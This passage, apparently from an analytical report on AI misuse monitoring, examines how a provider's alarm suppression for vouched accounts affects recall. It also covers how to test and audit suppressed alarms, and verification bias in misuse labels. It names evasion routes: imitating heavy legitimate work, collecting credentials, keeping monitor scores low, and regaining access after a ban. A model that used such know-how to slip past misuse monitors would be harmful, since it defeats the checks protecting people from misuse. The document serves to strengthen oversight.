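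For the most serious harms, the provider can refuse to suppress any alarm. Even under Red Team Access, Anthropic still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as testing high-risk safety systems. This protects against a misuser with perfect credentials but also obstructs the few people with a legitimate reason to do such work.

Biologists already face a similar burden. In August 2026, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists in *Expanding our support for scientists*. Applicants must lead a research group at an accredited university or non-profit institution and pass an institutional check, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre 10.000 cupos gratuitos y rebajados de Claude para científicos*. Even after passing this check, biologists and chemists must keep using Opus-class models for certain tasks while Anthropic works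 on controlled access to more advanced ones.

A provider can make a narrower exception for individual projects. Anthropic says that projects in a grant programme for rare disease research may be eligible for exemptions if they are likely to trigger its biology classifiers. Reviewing a project takes longer than checking a university's name, but it lets the provider examine what the work is for.

Finally, the provider can withdraw the discount when the context changes, for example when a tester leaves the firm, a client ends the contract or a company reports a stolen key. But honest users then lose their protection whenever a record is wrong or slow to update. An alarm alone is a poor reason to withdraw the discount permanently, because the context signal would then repeat the monitor's mistakes. The provider could instead suspend the discount while it checks with the client, and restore it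 if the work was authorised.

Withdrawal works only if the person cannot come back. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator regained access within days.

### Building a test that includes vouched misusers

To test whether suppression works, a provider needs labelled cases of both harmless heavy use and misuse. The harmless cases should come from several kinds of work, such as malware analysis, virology and large automated coding jobs. Someone should establish their purpose from evidence that neither the monitor nor the context signal uses.

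The misuse cases must include people with genuine credentials, or the test will overstate recall. Real examples are scarce, so the provider could ask trusted testers to attempt prohibited tasks from vouched accounts in a controlled setting. The provider would then know the testers' purpose in advance. With 100 attempts, it could measure recall to within about 10 percentage points. But staged attempts may differ from real ones, so good results would be only moderately reassuring.

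The provider should then calculate the results separately for each kind of activity. In this variation on the main example, the activity of 20 of the 100 misusers resembles heavy legitimate work. The monitor flags 16 of these 20, and 12 of those 16 are vouched for. It flags 64 of the other 80 misusers, and only 2 of those 64 are vouched for.

| Activity | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
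|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles heavy legitimate work | 80% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Everything else | 80% | 78% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| All | 80% | 66% | 0.3% | 0.11% |

Overall, recall falls by 14 points and false alarms fall by almost two thirds, which seems a tolerable trade. But in the first group, the monitor has nearly stopped working. A misuser who learned this would have a strong incentive to imitate that kind of work.

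Results for small groups are imprecise. Catching 4 of 20 misusers is consistent with a true recall from about 6% to 44%, so the provider should report the number of cases beside each percentage. The provider may still be able to act on such a result, because even 44% would be a large drop from 80%.

For every case, the test should record both whether the monitor raised an alarm and whether the account was vouched for, since separate accuracy figures don't show how often both signals are wrong about the same case. The two most useful counts are the flagged misusers who are vouched for, because suppression loses their cases, and the flagged harmless users who are not, because suppression doesn't help them. If half of the misusers in the main example are vouched for, the first count rises from 4 to 40, a problem that the count of false alarms doesn't show.

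### Auditing suppressed alarms

A test set goes out of date as users and attackers change, so the provider also needs to review some of the alarms it suppresses in live traffic. In the main example, it cancels 1,902 alarms, and 4 of them are real. If it reviews 300 at random, the probability that it finds none of the four is

$$\frac{1602}{1902}\times\frac{1601}{1901}\times\frac{1600}{1900}\times\frac{1599}{1899}\approx 0.50.$$

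Each fraction is the chance that one more real case is among the 1,602 alarms that nobody reviews, given that the previous ones were.

About half the time, then, the provider would estimate that suppression loses no real cases. Another 38% of the time, it would find exactly one and, scaling up from 300 alarms to 1,902, estimate that suppression loses about six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to review about 1,000 alarms. At 15 minutes each, that would take 250 hours, more than half of the 475 hours that cancelling the alarms saved.

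If 300 reviews find no real cases, there are unlikely to be more than about 17 among these alarms. If a missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, cancelling the alarms is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 19 are real, so a clean audit just about justifies it. If it is as bad as 1,000, the limit falls to about two, and 300 reviews are too few to show whether the number of real cases is below that.

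A small audit is much better at detecting a large change than at measuring the ordinary loss precisely. If half of the misusers were vouched for, 40 of the 1,938 suppressed alarms would be real. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of these on average and would miss all 40 about once in a thousand times. A monthly audit could therefore reveal that misusers had begun to collect credentials.

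The provider can find more real cases with the same 300 reviews by favoring alarms with high scores. Under the earlier assumption about scores, 192 of the 1,902 suppressed alarms have high scores, and two of those are real. Reviewing all 192 and a random 108 of the rest would be certain to include both. For an unbiased estimate, the provider would count each real case found in the low-scoring group about 16 times, because it reviewed only about one in 16 of that group's alarms. It should still sample that group because a careful misuser may be vouched for and also keep their scores low.

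These calculations assume that reviewers recognise all the misuse they see. If they recognise only half of real cases, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 rises from 50% to 72%. Reviewers may also dismiss an alarm because they know the account is vouched for, which would repeat the error the audit is meant to find. They should judge the activity before they learn the account's status, then check the context with its original source, such as the client, instead of trusting the record on file.

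Some cases will remain undecided, as Anthropic's biology cases did, and the provider should count them separately. If 300 reviews produce no confirmed misuse and three undecided cases, the estimated number of real misuse cases among all the suppressed alarms ranges from 0 to about 19, before accounting for sampling error.

### Labels that come only from reviewed alarms

The cases that reviewers already handle can't replace the audit, because the provider cancels every vouched alarm before anyone reviews it. In the main example, reviewers who examine only the remaining alarms will confirm 76 misusers, none of them vouched. If half of all misusers were vouched, reviewers would confirm 40, and again none would be vouched. In both cases, misusers would appear never to be vouched.

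Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more thorough examination that determines whether the test was right. The same labels would also give the monitor a recall of 100%, because every confirmed misuser had triggered an alarm.

The bias can reinforce itself. If the provider trains its next monitor on these labels and includes vouched status as an input, the monitor will learn that vouched accounts are always harmless. It will then give vouched misusers lower scores, so fewer of them will reach the pool of suppressed alarms that the audit samples.

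Published collections of misuse cases have a similar limitation. Anthropic analysed the methods of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and it selected those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The collection is useful for its intended purpose of studying how attackers work, but a provider that used it to calculate recall would get too high a figure, because the collection leaves out misusers whom both methods missed.

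A random audit of suppressed alarms corrects part of the bias if the provider weights the results properly. Each of the 300 reviewed alarms should count as about 6.3 suppressed alarms, and each alarm left in the ordinary queue should count as one. But the audit cannot find the 20 misusers who never raised an alarm. They are among 996,940 accounts, and a random review of 10,000 of those would have only an 18% chance of finding any of them.

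To find misusers who are vouched for, the provider needs leads that do not come from its monitor, such as reports from victims, police or other AI companies. Even a few could show whether misusers are often vouched for. Suppose outside reports lead to ten confirmed misusers, and misusers who are vouched for are as likely to be reported as others. The chance that three or more of the ten are vouched for is about 1% if 5% of all misusers are, and about 95% if 50% are.
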